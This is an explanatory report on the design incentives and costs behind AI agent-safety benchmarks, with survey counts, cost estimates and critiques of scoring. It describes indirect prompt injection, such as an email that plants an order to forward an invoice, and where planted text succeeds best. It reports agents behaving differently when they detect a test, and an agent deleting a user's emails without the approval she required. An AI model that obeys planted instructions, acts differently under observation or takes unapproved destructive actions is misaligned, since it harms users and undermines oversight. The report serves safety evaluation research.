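# Incentives That Push AI Safety Benchmarks Toward Convenient Designs

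## What makes a safety benchmark convenient for its authors

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure how often an AI system behaves unsafely. Since 2023, many of these benchmarks have tested agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. Because they have these tools, agents can delete files or send money as well as write something objectionable. Researchers use benchmark scores to compare defences, and companies report some of them when they release a model.

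In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 such benchmarks and found that most have similar designs, with a closed test environment, a short list of tools for the agent and scoring by a fixed rule. Authors may pick these designs because they take the fewest resources and are the easiest to publish. Judging this explanation requires knowing which design options authors have and which of them take the most resources.

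### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an email agent will follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a message. The user asks the agent to summarize the morning's mail, and one message contains, in the middle of ordinary text, an instruction to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives the user's request and the emails as the same kind of text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data.

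The task here consists of the user's request, the planted order and a definition of success. The environment is the mailbox and anything else the agent can act on. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the scaffold and the model together.

A scoring rule then turns each run (one attempt by one agent at one task) into a verdict. The rule can depend on what the agent wrote or on what it changed, and these may differ. In Anthropic's example, an agent writes that it has booked a flight, but the airline's database holds no reservation. The last step is to report a number, usually the attack success rate, which is 12% if the agent forwards the invoice in 12 runs out of 100.

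### The choices an author faces

A planted message is one source of pressure on an agent. In Li and colleagues' scheme, pressure can also come from the user, who might ask the agent to write a phishing email, or from incentives in the task, such as a target for answered complaints that the agent can reach only by breaking company policy. It can come from the agent's own tendencies, for instance when it reads in the mailbox that the company plans to shut it down, or from other agents on the same thread. A model that withstands one kind of pressure may fail under another, since refusing a harmful request and ignoring a planted one require different abilities.

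Environment fidelity is how closely the test environment resembles the systems an agent would meet in use. A sandboxed environment offers structured or simulated tools in isolation. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents its whole inbox as objects in a Python program and fills it with invented mail. A containerised environment runs real software inside an isolated container. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gives its agents a working shell and browser and local copies of a file-sharing site and a code-hosting site.

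In a live environment, the agent acts on real external systems. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) came close to this in *LivePI*. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, on a virtual server with a real Gmail account, chat accounts and cryptocurrency wallet, all of which the researchers controlled. Some benchmarks are hard to assign to a single level, so any count by level carries some error. For example, Li and colleagues class AgentDojo as containerised, although its inbox is made of program objects, which fits the sandboxed level better.

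The author also decides which tools the agent gets. AgentDojo's suite for email, calendar and cloud storage has 24 tools. An agent with a shell isn't limited to a fixed list, and can reach the same goal in ways the author never thought of.

In rule-based scoring, a program checks the final state or the actions taken against a fixed rule, such as whether the sent folder contains a message to the attacker's address. A model judge is a language model that reads the run and labels it safe or unsafe. Some benchmarks use both, and a few rely on rubrics that people write for each task.

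Benchmark authors also choose what counts as a failure. It may be a single forbidden action, a harmful result, or a tendency that shows only across many scenarios. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks of all kinds and found only 36 that distinguish levels of severity. Under a yes-or-no rule, forwarding a newsletter to a stranger counts the same as forwarding a password.

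Finally, the author can choose whether to measure if the agent completes its legitimate tasks. If a benchmark measures only safety, an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. AgentDojo reports task completion alongside security. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) combines completion and safety into one score, which credits a task only if the agent completed it while following every applicable policy. Across the three web agents tested, that score averaged less than two-thirds of the plain completion rate.

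*Harness Matters* (2026), which tests web agents, counts a failed attack as resistance only if the agent can carry out the corresponding harmless task. Consider a hypothetical agent that obeys 10 of 100 planted orders and can do the harmless equivalent in only 50 of the other 90 cases. A benchmark that measures only safety would put its resistance at 90%. The stricter rule credits it with only 50 cases, because in the remaining 40 the agent may have been unable to do what the attacker wanted.

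### Convenience as a cost to the author

A convenient design requires far fewer resources to build, run, score and maintain than a demanding one, so its authors can publish it quickly.

Building a benchmark means writing the tasks, filling the environment and connecting the tools. Running it requires model calls, machines and resetting the environment between runs. Leftovers from earlier runs distort results. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history of earlier attempts. The reset is easy to automate in a sandbox. *HarnessRisk* (2026) gives every run a fresh workspace, mock email and payment services, and made-up credentials. A real mailbox needs a person or additional software to clear and refill it.

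Maintenance is the part of benchmark work that authors can most easily skip. Skipping it saves them effort, but the people who rely on the benchmark's scores bear the consequences. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) recall that researchers kept using intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, though the data had become obsolete within two years of release.

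The four parts conflict most plainly in scoring. A rule costs almost nothing to apply and gives the same verdict every time, but somebody has to write one for each task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 starting tasks and their checks by hand, and report that a sound check often took several revisions after they had watched what agents did. With a model judge, one prompt can serve hundreds of tasks, but every run needs another model call, and people have to compare a sample of the verdicts with their own.

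Authors have found ways to get more test cases from the checks they write by hand. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task in a suite with every attacker's goal, so the email suite's 40 tasks and 6 goals need only 46 checks but yield 240 test cases. They avoided using a model as the judge partly because it might also follow the attacker's planted instructions when it read them.

Neither method replaces the other, so an author who wants both kinds of coverage has to bear the expense of both. Rules miss attempts that fail halfway, while judges miss small concrete harms, especially those involving passwords and keys. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues applied both methods to the same runs of GPT-4o, the judge found unsafe behaviour in 66% of the tasks where the agent had reached the risky point, and the rules found it in 33%. For Claude Sonnet 4 both rates were 49%, but in 15% of tasks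 the judge passed a run in which the rules detected real damage.

Most designs are convenient in some respects and demanding in others. *EmailBench* (2026), which tests office work in a synthetic mailbox, is easy to score because it uses fixed checks, but it took considerable work to build because it offers the agent 119 different operations.

### The email test in two versions

| | Convenient version | Demanding version |
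|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Twenty invented messages inside a program | Real mail software, a test account, weeks of correspondence |
| Tools | Five: list, read, search, send, delete | Mail, browser, shell, files and whatever the agent can install |
| Scoring | A check for one forbidden call, sending to the attacker's address | Checks of actual effects, plus a model judge and some human review |
| Failure | Yes or no | Graded, from an unsent draft to a leaked password |
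| Useful work | Left out | Measured with and without the attack |

AgentDojo is close to the left-hand column and LivePI is close to the right-hand column. Neither fits exactly, because AgentDojo measures useful work and LivePI does not grade harm.

The convenient version makes comparison easy because a researcher can run it on a dozen models under the same conditions, change one phrase in the planted message, run it again and attribute the difference to that phrase. But it cannot distinguish an agent that resisted the message from one that never opened it. The check also misses an agent that leaks the invoice some other way, such as by quoting it in a reply to a different address.

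Small, tidy test environments may also change the behaviour under study. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues asked six models to identify the purpose of runs from four prompt-injection benchmarks, including AgentDojo. The models classed more than half of the runs from each benchmark as tests. On one benchmark, an explicit hint that the agent was being tested lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while a neutral hint of the same length had no such effect.

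Twenty messages also cannot supply a long history. In February 2026 OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, according to the OECD incident record *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes her explanation that the routine had worked well on her "toy inbox", but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaced the session so far with a summary that left out her instruction.

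Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduced the failure. Their agent made no unapproved deletions in 100 sessions before compaction and made some in 30 of 100 afterwards. Nobody had attacked the agent in either case, so this danger is different from planted instructions, but a short test would still miss it. The agent had tools only to list, read and delete mail. Exposing the fault took a long session but not many tools, which suggests that an author can sometimes include only the demanding feature that matters.

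The demanding version includes the parts of the system that a benchmark author would otherwise have to imagine, such as delivery, contacts, logins and the scaffold that people actually use. Zhao and colleagues found that instructions posted in group chats succeeded in all 15 cases for each of five models. They traced this at least partly to OpenClaw, which passed group members' messages to the model under the same label as the user's own requests. A researcher who writes a simple scaffold for a sandbox would probably never encounter that fault.

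More demanding tests give less precise results. Zhao and colleagues had 50 email cases per model, so the lowest rate they report for email, 2%, is a single message, and they acknowledge that repeated runs and confidence intervals would have made the uncertainty clearer. Complicated environments also waste runs. In OpenAgentSafety, agents failed 35–49% of the tasks before they reached the point of danger, typically because they could not navigate a site or log in. Even the demanding tests use test accounts, so they cannot show how often such attacks succeed across the many organisations that use these agents.

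### Low quality, low difficulty and saturation

Closed environments are convenient, but there are also good reasons to use them. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that live testing sacrifices both safety and comparability. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) adds that running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the leaks and damage that the test is meant to forecast. EmailBench uses synthetic mail partly to avoid publishing anyone's private correspondence.

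Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, is a better guide to quality, and it depends on the claim being made. The convenient email test measures how often a model follows blunt planted orders, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe to trust with a mailbox.

How hard a benchmark is to build doesn't determine how hard it is for models. LivePI was laborious to set up, yet its email attacks succeeded only 2–20% of the time. In *WARP*, whose tasks run in a synthetic browser environment, attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time. The attacks and models differ, so the two figures are weak evidence of which setting is more dangerous.

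A benchmark is saturated when most models score so well that it no longer separates them, which depends as much on the date as on the design. InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark with simulated tools, was as convenient at release as it is now, but it could still separate models then. GPT-4 originally obeyed planted instructions in 24% of cases, and in 47% with a stronger attack prompt. When Li and colleagues tested twelve models on InjecAgent in 2026, most had rates near zero on the basic version, so the researchers switched to the stronger one, where ten of the twelve had a rate of zero.

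## How concentrated the existing designs are

The main evidence that agent-safety benchmarks resemble one another is the survey by Li and colleagues. Between January and March 2026, they searched four scholarly databases with combinations of words for agents, safety and testing, followed citations from three early benchmarks, and went through the proceedings of five conferences. A benchmark qualified if it tested agents that could use tools, run code or act on an environment, if it measured safety explicitly, and if it came with published data, code or a method detailed enough to repeat. Forty benchmarks qualified; 27 date from 2025 or early 2026, and 17 had passed peer review.

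These criteria somewhat favour closed designs. A test on real websites is hard to repeat because the websites change, so a live benchmark is more likely to fail the last requirement. The counts also leave out companies' private tests. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) complain in *WASP*, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, that many of the tests in system cards (companies' reports of their tests on a model at release) are not public. The counts therefore describe published research benchmarks, and safety testing as a whole may be more varied.

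### Counts on six axes

Li and colleagues gave each benchmark one category on each of six axes.

| Axis | Benchmarks, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Content in the environment 13; other agents 9; incentives in the task 8; the agent's own tendencies 6; the user 4 |
| Environment fidelity | Sandboxed 34; containerised 4; live 1; emulated by a language model 1 |
| Tools | Limited set 26; open-ended 7; planning with memory 6; text only 1 |
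| Scoring | Rule-based 28; model judge 7; both 4; human-written rubrics 1 |
| What counts as failure | Single action 16; pattern across scenarios 11; outcome of the task 10; underlying disposition 3 |
| Useful work | Not measured (safety-only) 24; reported separately 12; combined with safety in one score 3; wrongful refusals measured 1 |

Most authors made the same choice on four axes: a sandboxed environment (85%), a limited set of tools (65%), rule-based scoring (70%) and safety-only measurement (60%). No choice has a majority on the other two axes. Authors differ a good deal over which danger to test and what counts as a failure, but much less over the kind of environment they test it in.

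The pattern also varies by subject. All nine benchmarks for groups of agents are sandboxed and offer a limited set of tools. All six that test an agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, are also sandboxed. But both benchmarks in the survey's group on following rules and constraints, ST-WebAgentBench and ODCV-Bench, use containers. ODCV-Bench gives an agent a performance target and checks whether it breaks legal or ethical rules to reach it.

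The six axes leave out whether a score is graded or simply pass/fail. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use the proportion of passes or failures as their main or only measure. Of the 36 that distinguish levels of severity, only 14 justify the levels with prior research, industry standards or usage policies. The review also found that 170 benchmarks (81%) test only risks that researchers already understand, with triggers fixed in advance, such as a list of known jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new versions of familiar risks, and the other seven look beyond familiar risks.

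Many of those 210 benchmarks are sets of prompts that need no environment, so the difficulty of building environments can't fully explain pass/fail scoring. The review is not fully independent of the agent survey because both include MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that tests whether agents pursue rewards unethically.

Weak measurement is also common outside safety. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons. Li and colleagues excluded benchmarks that test only ability, so their counts can't be used to tell whether safety benchmarks are more alike than others.

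### Popular choices and popular combinations

Given the totals above, anywhere from 0 to 24 of the 40 benchmarks could combine all four popular choices, so the majorities on each axis alone do not show that most benchmarks share one design. If the four choices were independent, the expected number would be 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 40, or about 9.3.

The actual number is 11, based on the coding of each benchmark in the survey's appendix. Agent Security Bench, InjecAgent, MCP-SafetyBench and SafeToolBench test responses to hostile content or instructions. AgentLeak, MultiAgentFraudBench, BAD-ACTS and SafeAgents test groups of agents. PropensityBench, Scheming Propensity and Shutdown Resistance test an agent's own tendencies.

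An excess of fewer than two benchmarks is unremarkable. If one shuffled the choices at random among the 40 benchmarks, keeping the total for each choice fixed, the count would have a standard deviation of about 1.8. The rest of the distribution is also close to what independence predicts:

| Popular choices in one benchmark | Actual number | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 11 | 9.3 |
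| Three | 15 | 16.8 |
| Two | 11 | 10.8 |
| One | 1 | 2.9 |
| None | 2 | 0.3 |

The field seems to have several common design habits but no single template that most benchmarks follow in full. No combination of choices across all six axes appears in more than four benchmarks. Still, 26 of the 40 include at least three of the popular choices, so a typical benchmark departs from the common pattern in at most one respect.

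The evidence that authors choose what is convenient is mixed. The convenient options barely cluster, although authors short of time and money might be expected to choose them on every axis. However, a sample of 40 would reveal only strong clustering, and an author may save time and money on the environment to put more into scoring.

The more demanding design choices may cluster. ODCV-Bench and OpenAgentSafety make none of the four popular choices. Both give the agent a shell, which needs a real operating system, so open-ended tools and containers tend to appear together. Three of the seven benchmarks with open-ended tools fall outside the sandboxed category, compared with three of the other 33.

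### How reliable the codings are

Li and colleagues report that their first author read every paper and made the initial assignment of risks to each benchmark. Three language models then checked for mistakes and suggested no change in 99.1% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that this figure probably overstates reliability, because the models saw the existing answers. They don't describe a second coder or a check by models for the six design axes. The first author also led the work on ODCV-Bench, one of the 40 benchmarks he classified.

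At least two of the fidelity codings look wrong. One labels AgentDojo as containerised, but Debenedetti and colleagues describe no container. According to NIST, the US standards agency, staff at its AI centre, CAISI, later extended AgentDojo by giving the agent a command line inside a container. Li and colleagues ran a version with a workspace from this extension, which may explain the label, although their version didn't include the tasks that need a container.

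WASP is the only benchmark in the live category, but it belongs in the containerised category because it runs real web software in isolation. Evtimov and colleagues built the isolated environment to avoid affecting real users or the live web. Their agents work on a clone of the code-hosting site GitLab and on an open-source forum that stands in for Reddit, both filled with pages copied from the original sites. The misclassification may have come from the paper's mention of a "live server" inside the sandbox.

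With both corrections, 35 benchmarks are sandboxed, four are containerised, one uses a language model to emulate its tools, and none is live. The number that make all four popular choices stays at 11, because AgentDojo also measures useful work. Two other benchmarks counted as sandboxed might belong one level higher, since the survey's own comparison table lists real tool servers for MCP-SafetyBench and a mixture of real and simulated tools for RAS-Eval. Moving both would still leave 33 of the 40 benchmarks sandboxed, so the main finding about fidelity is fairly safe.

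The codings for tools are less certain. PoisonedRAG and SafeRAG test systems that look up documents and answer questions from them, but Li and colleagues place both in the category for agents that plan over many steps and keep a memory. If both counted as tests with limited tools, 13 benchmarks would have all four popular choices, compared with an expected 10. That excess is somewhat larger, but chance could still produce it.

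The survey is inconsistent about scoring. Its text describes model judges as the dominant method, but its table lists 28 rule-based benchmarks and seven that use only a judge. The text may reflect an impression of the wider literature. For judges to outnumber rules within the survey, at least 11 of the 28 rule-based codings would have to be wrong, or nine if benchmarks that use both methods were counted as judge-scored. Some codings are debatable (the table lists AgentHarm under human rubrics, but a language model applies them), but errors on that scale seem unlikely, so the table is the better guide.

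### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues also tested whether different benchmarks rank the same models as safest. They ran each of twelve models on 50 AgentHarm tasks, in which users ask for harmful acts, and on 250 AgentDojo cases and 50 InjecAgent cases, in which the environment contains planted instructions. For the fourth benchmark, ODCV-Bench, they used its published scores.

The measure of agreement is Kendall's W, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1. The calculation covers eleven models because one had no AgentHarm score. Each benchmark ranks the models, and a model's total is the sum of its four ranks. If all four benchmarks agreed perfectly, the safest model would total 4 and the least safe 44. If they disagreed, the totals would bunch around 24. Without ties, the formula is W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S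 is the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average.

Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 with p = 0.94. The p-value means that four unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time. With so few benchmarks and models, W has to reach about 0.46 before p falls below 0.05, so the result doesn't prove that the rankings are unrelated. The individual rankings are also rough. Ten of the eleven models tied at zero on InjecAgent, and nine scored between 4% and 16% on AgentHarm, with overlapping confidence intervals.

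The AgentDojo scores may even be inverted. The survey reports that planted instructions succeeded in nearly every AgentDojo case against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but never on InjecAgent, which tests the same risk. The survey ran AgentDojo in Inspect, the UK government's evaluation software. The documentation for the Inspect version of AgentDojo gives attack success rates of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% for GPT-4o, both much older models.

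Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, also ran GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo. They found that testing only attacks in tool outputs understated the model's worst attack success rate by 29.4 percentage points, so the rate for those attacks was at most about 71%.

A confusing name could account for this. In the original AgentDojo, the function called "security" checks whether the attacker achieved their goal, so a positive result means the attack succeeded. In a single line, the Inspect documentation describes security as both avoiding the attacker's goal and the attack success rate. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus security. If the software returned 1 for each successful attack, their column would show the share of attacks that failed.

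Reversing the AgentDojo column would change the conclusion. Grok 4.20, the least safe of the eleven models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, would also become the least safe on AgentDojo. The correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, the strongest between any two of the benchmarks, would change from −0.53 to +0.53. Calculated from the survey's rounded scores with the usual correction for ties, W is about 0.19 with the original column and about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01) with the column reversed.

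Li and colleagues defend the 100% scores because models rank similarly across AgentDojo's different workspaces, but the rankings would be just as consistent if the column were reversed. The error is only suspected, and checking the survey's released result files could confirm it or rule it out. Until then, the W of 0.10 is weak evidence that the benchmarks disagree.

### Disagreement and convenience

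Even if W really is 0.10, that doesn't show that convenient designs cause errors. Refusing harmful requests and ignoring planted instructions are different abilities, so two accurate tests of them can rank models differently. The four benchmarks also differ in their environments, tools and scoring, so nobody can tell from the rankings alone which difference made them disagree. A fair test of a design choice would change only that choice and keep the risk, tasks and models the same.

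Sakib and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on AgentDojo. They placed identical attack text either in a tool's output or in its description, which the agent reads before deciding which tool to use. They tested thirteen models on both versions, with the same tasks and scoring rules. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, which model was more vulnerable depended on where the text was placed. Gemini-3-Flash followed the planted instruction 8.8% of the time when it was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Most models showed a smaller effect. Testing only tool outputs understated the higher of a model's two rates by an average of 9.1 percentage points, but the median was 1.4.

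Both versions use a limited set of simulated tools and rule-based scoring, and they would be classified the same way on the survey's six axes. A choice that takes an author very little effort can therefore change which model looks safer, and two benchmarks may disagree for reasons unrelated to how convenient they are.

The choice of attack goal has a similar effect. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed attack goals with goals close to a correct answer, such as an announcement that gives the wrong starting time. With three attempts per case, the closer goals succeeded more often against all seven models tested. On language tasks, the success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist planted instructions, rose from 3.2% with fixed goals to 36.7% when the goal was an incorrect answer and 18.4% when it was a harmful one.

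Part of the increase comes from counting milder failures, such as a wrong starting time, which usually matters less than a stolen password. But the missed failures were real, and Gong and colleagues found them without a more realistic environment. They used tasks from existing datasets, had a language model propose the attack goals, and combined automatic checks with human validation.

### Whether realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour

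Li and colleagues claim that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently show more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks. Their main example compares ToolEmu with OpenAgentSafety. In ToolEmu, a language model invents the tools' responses, which is quicker than building the tools, while OpenAgentSafety runs in containers. ToolEmu's failure rate is 23.9%, and OpenAgentSafety's rates for harmless user requests are 50–86%.

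These figures are not comparable. The 23.9% is for the safest agent in ToolEmu, a benchmark from 2023, while the OpenAgentSafety figure is a range. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, models and scoring. OpenAgentSafety's rates leave out the 35–49% of tasks that agents failed before reaching the point of danger. As a share of all tasks, its range would be very roughly 26–56%. Human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged, so its true rate may be lower than 23.9%, which would favour the claim.

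Other benchmarks in the survey do not fit the claim. Agent-SafetyBench tests unsafe tool use in simulated environments, and its 16 agents averaged a safety score of 30.4% for behaviour. That implies they behaved unsafely in about 70% of cases, which is well within OpenAgentSafety's range. In Agent Security Bench, which is also sandboxed, the highest average attack success rate is 84.3%. LivePI, which is not in the survey, uses real accounts, but its email attacks seldom succeeded.

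Realism can also lower the measured rate, because a realistic attack may take several steps that the agent cannot complete. In WASP, Evtimov and colleagues found that agents began to follow the planted instructions in 16–86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0–17%. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and more capable agents would probably complete more of these attacks. Li and colleagues likewise warn that agents can appear safe because they are incompetent, but their warning doesn't show that realistic environments produce higher rates.

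The browser benchmark WARP offers a better comparison, because Jasmine Li and colleagues ran the same six models on several benchmarks. Attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time on WARP, 27.0% on WASP and 22.3% on DoomArena, another test of browser agents. WARP's tasks are more realistic, but they were also designed to be challenging, so realism is not the only difference. WARP and WASP both use isolated websites from the same family of test environments, WebArena, so most of the gap of more than 50 percentage points between them probably comes from the tasks and attacks, which a benchmark designer can change without building a more realistic environment.

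## The cost of building, running and scoring a benchmark

Closed test environments cost less, which is the most obvious reason to choose one. A benchmark's authors pay to build it and to test the first models on it. Later users pay to test their own models, and outsiders may be harmed if an agent escapes the test environment. Authors therefore have more reason to reduce the cost of building a benchmark than the cost to others of running it.

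### Building

Skilled labour makes up most of the cost of building a benchmark. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web research tasks, took at least 1,000 hours of work to build its 130 tasks and the scripts that judge them, or nearly 8 hours per task. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a software company with its own internal websites, and some of its more complex tasks took over 10 hours each to design, build, test and verify. *SpecOps* (2026), a paper on automated agent testing, puts the design time for the whole simulated company at more than 3,000 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, the labour would cost about $50,000 for *Mind2Web 2* and $150,000 for *TheAgentCompany*.

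A safety benchmark that uses real software takes the same kind of work to build as a capability benchmark that does. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether agents harm a task that is already running when it competes with their own task for a shared resource. Each of its 268 cases needs its own container with a working first task, a second task for the agent and a real conflict between them. Anyone who adds a case has to set up and debug the environment, write a grader and validate the result.

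Writing a reliable check can take longer than writing the task. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle construction finance, offers 35 mock applications and 1,014 task specifications, but it had working checks for only 54 tasks when it was published. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. They spent several weeks on the grading rubric for each paper, working with one of its original authors, and found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality, so more money would not have quickly sped up the work.

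Reviewing tasks adds to the labour of building a benchmark. For *AgencyBench* (2026), 20 experts built 138 tasks. A separate panel of four reviewed each task and sent it back for revision if any member disagreed.

The authors must do all this work, most of it before they have any results. They can avoid much of it by copying an existing environment. Universities already pay for students' and researchers' time, so academic authors may experience building a benchmark mainly as a delay, whereas they are billed for model calls.

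### Running

The most detailed public record of running costs comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on nine benchmarks of ability. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Benchmarks also took time. Before HAL, setting up a single one could take a person-week, and running its tasks one after another could take weeks. HAL's shared software and hundreds of virtual machines reduced both to hours.

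In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) calculated that HAL's median cost per task ranges from $0.18 for programming-contest problems to $3.26 for repairing code in real repositories. Within the code-repair benchmark, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and scaffold.

The $1.84 figure is probably too high. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that HAL's software counted some model calls twice. Across 133 evaluations, each testing one agent on a whole benchmark, the reported cost was 36.5% above the true cost. If that error applied to all of HAL, the true average would be about $1.35. HAL also ignores the discounts that companies give when a model rereads the same text, according to a note on Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

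More recent costs are in the same range. Evaluating a web agent on 300 tasks in *WebArena-Pro* (2026) cost between $166 and about $800, or $0.55 to $2.67 per task, excluding the cost of hosting the websites.

Running each task several times multiplies the cost of a benchmark. HAL mostly ran each agent once per task, but agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The Hugging Face community article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a customer service example in which performance fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. Running each task eight times would raise HAL's total from $40,000 to about $320,000. Safety tests need repeats at least as much. If an agent leaks a password in one run out of eight, a single run will miss the leak seven times out of eight.

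PaperBench is far more expensive than HAL's benchmarks. Starace and colleagues estimated that one agent's attempt at one paper cost $400 in model calls, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading by a model added $66 per paper. The Hugging Face article puts the total for one agent, including computing, at about $9,500.

Starace and colleagues also released a reduced version that grades the agent's code without running it, to make the benchmark affordable for more groups. They expected this to halve the cost of the attempts to $4,000 and cut grading to $10 per paper, for a total of about $4,200. But scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48 for OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 43.4% on the reduced version and 24.4% on the full one. The reduced version measures whether an agent can write plausible code, which is only part of replicating a paper.

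### A budget for twelve models

Comparing 12 models on 200 safety tasks, with each model attempting each task five times, takes 12 × 200 × 5 = 12,000 runs. At HAL's average cost per run, that would come to about $22,000, or $16,000 if Liu's correction applies to every run.

The same number of static questions, which a model answers once without tools, would cost $120 at an assumed one cent each. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) supports this assumption, estimating that Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs less than one cent per question on 12 of the paper's 19 static benchmarks.

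| Kind of test | Cost per run | 12,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Static question (assumed) | $0.01 | $120 |
| Customer service with a simulated airline database (HAL median) | $0.44 | $5,280 |
| Tasks on live websites (HAL median) | $0.92 | $11,040 |
| All HAL benchmarks (average) | $1.84 | $22,080 |
| Code repair in real repositories (HAL median) | $3.26 | $39,120 |

The largest proportional increase in running costs is from static questions to any kind of agent test. Among agent tests, the cost of model calls does not rise steadily as the environment becomes more realistic. For example, tasks on live websites cost less than code repair on local copies. The length of a run and the price of the model seem to matter more. Running costs therefore give authors a strong reason to prefer static questions to agent tests, but a much weaker reason to prefer a sandboxed environment to a containerised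 one.

These prices leave out the machines that host an environment and the time spent waiting for it. Even here, a more realistic environment doesn't necessarily take up a larger share of the time. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that interaction with the environment took about 34% of evaluation time on WebArena, which runs real web software, and 41% on τ²-bench, where a language model plays the customer.

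Running costs also do little to explain why 24 of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' survey measure only safety. AgentDojo's email suite has 240 attack cases built from 40 ordinary tasks, so running those tasks without an attack as well adds only a sixth to the number of runs.

### Why agent tests shrink so little

Running fewer tasks reduces the cost, and this works extremely well for static tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) reduced the computation for HELM, a large collection of static tests, by a factor of up to 200 while keeping models close to their original ranks. Its method gives every model a small test, then tests only those near the top more thoroughly, because few people care whether a model ranks 25th or 40th. Other researchers cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, according to the Hugging Face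 article. A small selection keeps most of the information because many of the thousands of questions separate strong models from weak ones in much the same way.

Agent benchmarks are much harder to shorten. The HAL benchmarks that Ndzomga studied have only 45 to 307 tasks each. Across those benchmarks and one other, the average correlation between pairs of tasks was only 0.03 to 0.30, so success on one task does little to predict success on another. Rankings also have to hold when the scaffold changes, and every remaining task still needs a full run with many model calls.

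Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed. If a share *p* of agents pass a task, the information it gives about differences in ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for a task that half of them pass and about 0.05 for one that only 5% pass. This filter cut the number of tasks to run by 44–70%, or a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. The Hugging Face article gives the factor as 2 to 3.5.

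For agents whose scaffolds had played no part in choosing the tasks, the smaller test's rankings remained more accurate than its score predictions. The best selection method still put about 90% of pairs in the right order. But R², which measures how well the smaller test predicts the full scores and equals 1 for a perfect prediction, fell to 0.65 overall for these agents. On one web benchmark it was negative, so guessing the average score for every agent would have been more accurate.

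That is a problem for safety benchmarks, whose readers usually want to know how often an agent behaves unsafely as well as which agent is safest. The filter would also remove tasks that almost every agent handles safely, and some of those may catch a rare but severe failure.

A newer method saves more when the aim is to estimate one agent's score. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) selected a fifth of the tasks in a code-repair benchmark, making sure the selection covered the benchmark's categories. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this reduced the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimate was within 0.8 percentage points of the score on the full benchmark. This was one of their better examples, and no selection method was best on all ten benchmarks they tried.

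Asgari and colleagues also had a language model pick the tasks that looked hardest. In the same example, 53.0% of those tasks exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of tasks picked at random. A safety researcher looking for failures could save money this way, but a failure rate calculated from those tasks would be nearly twice the true rate.

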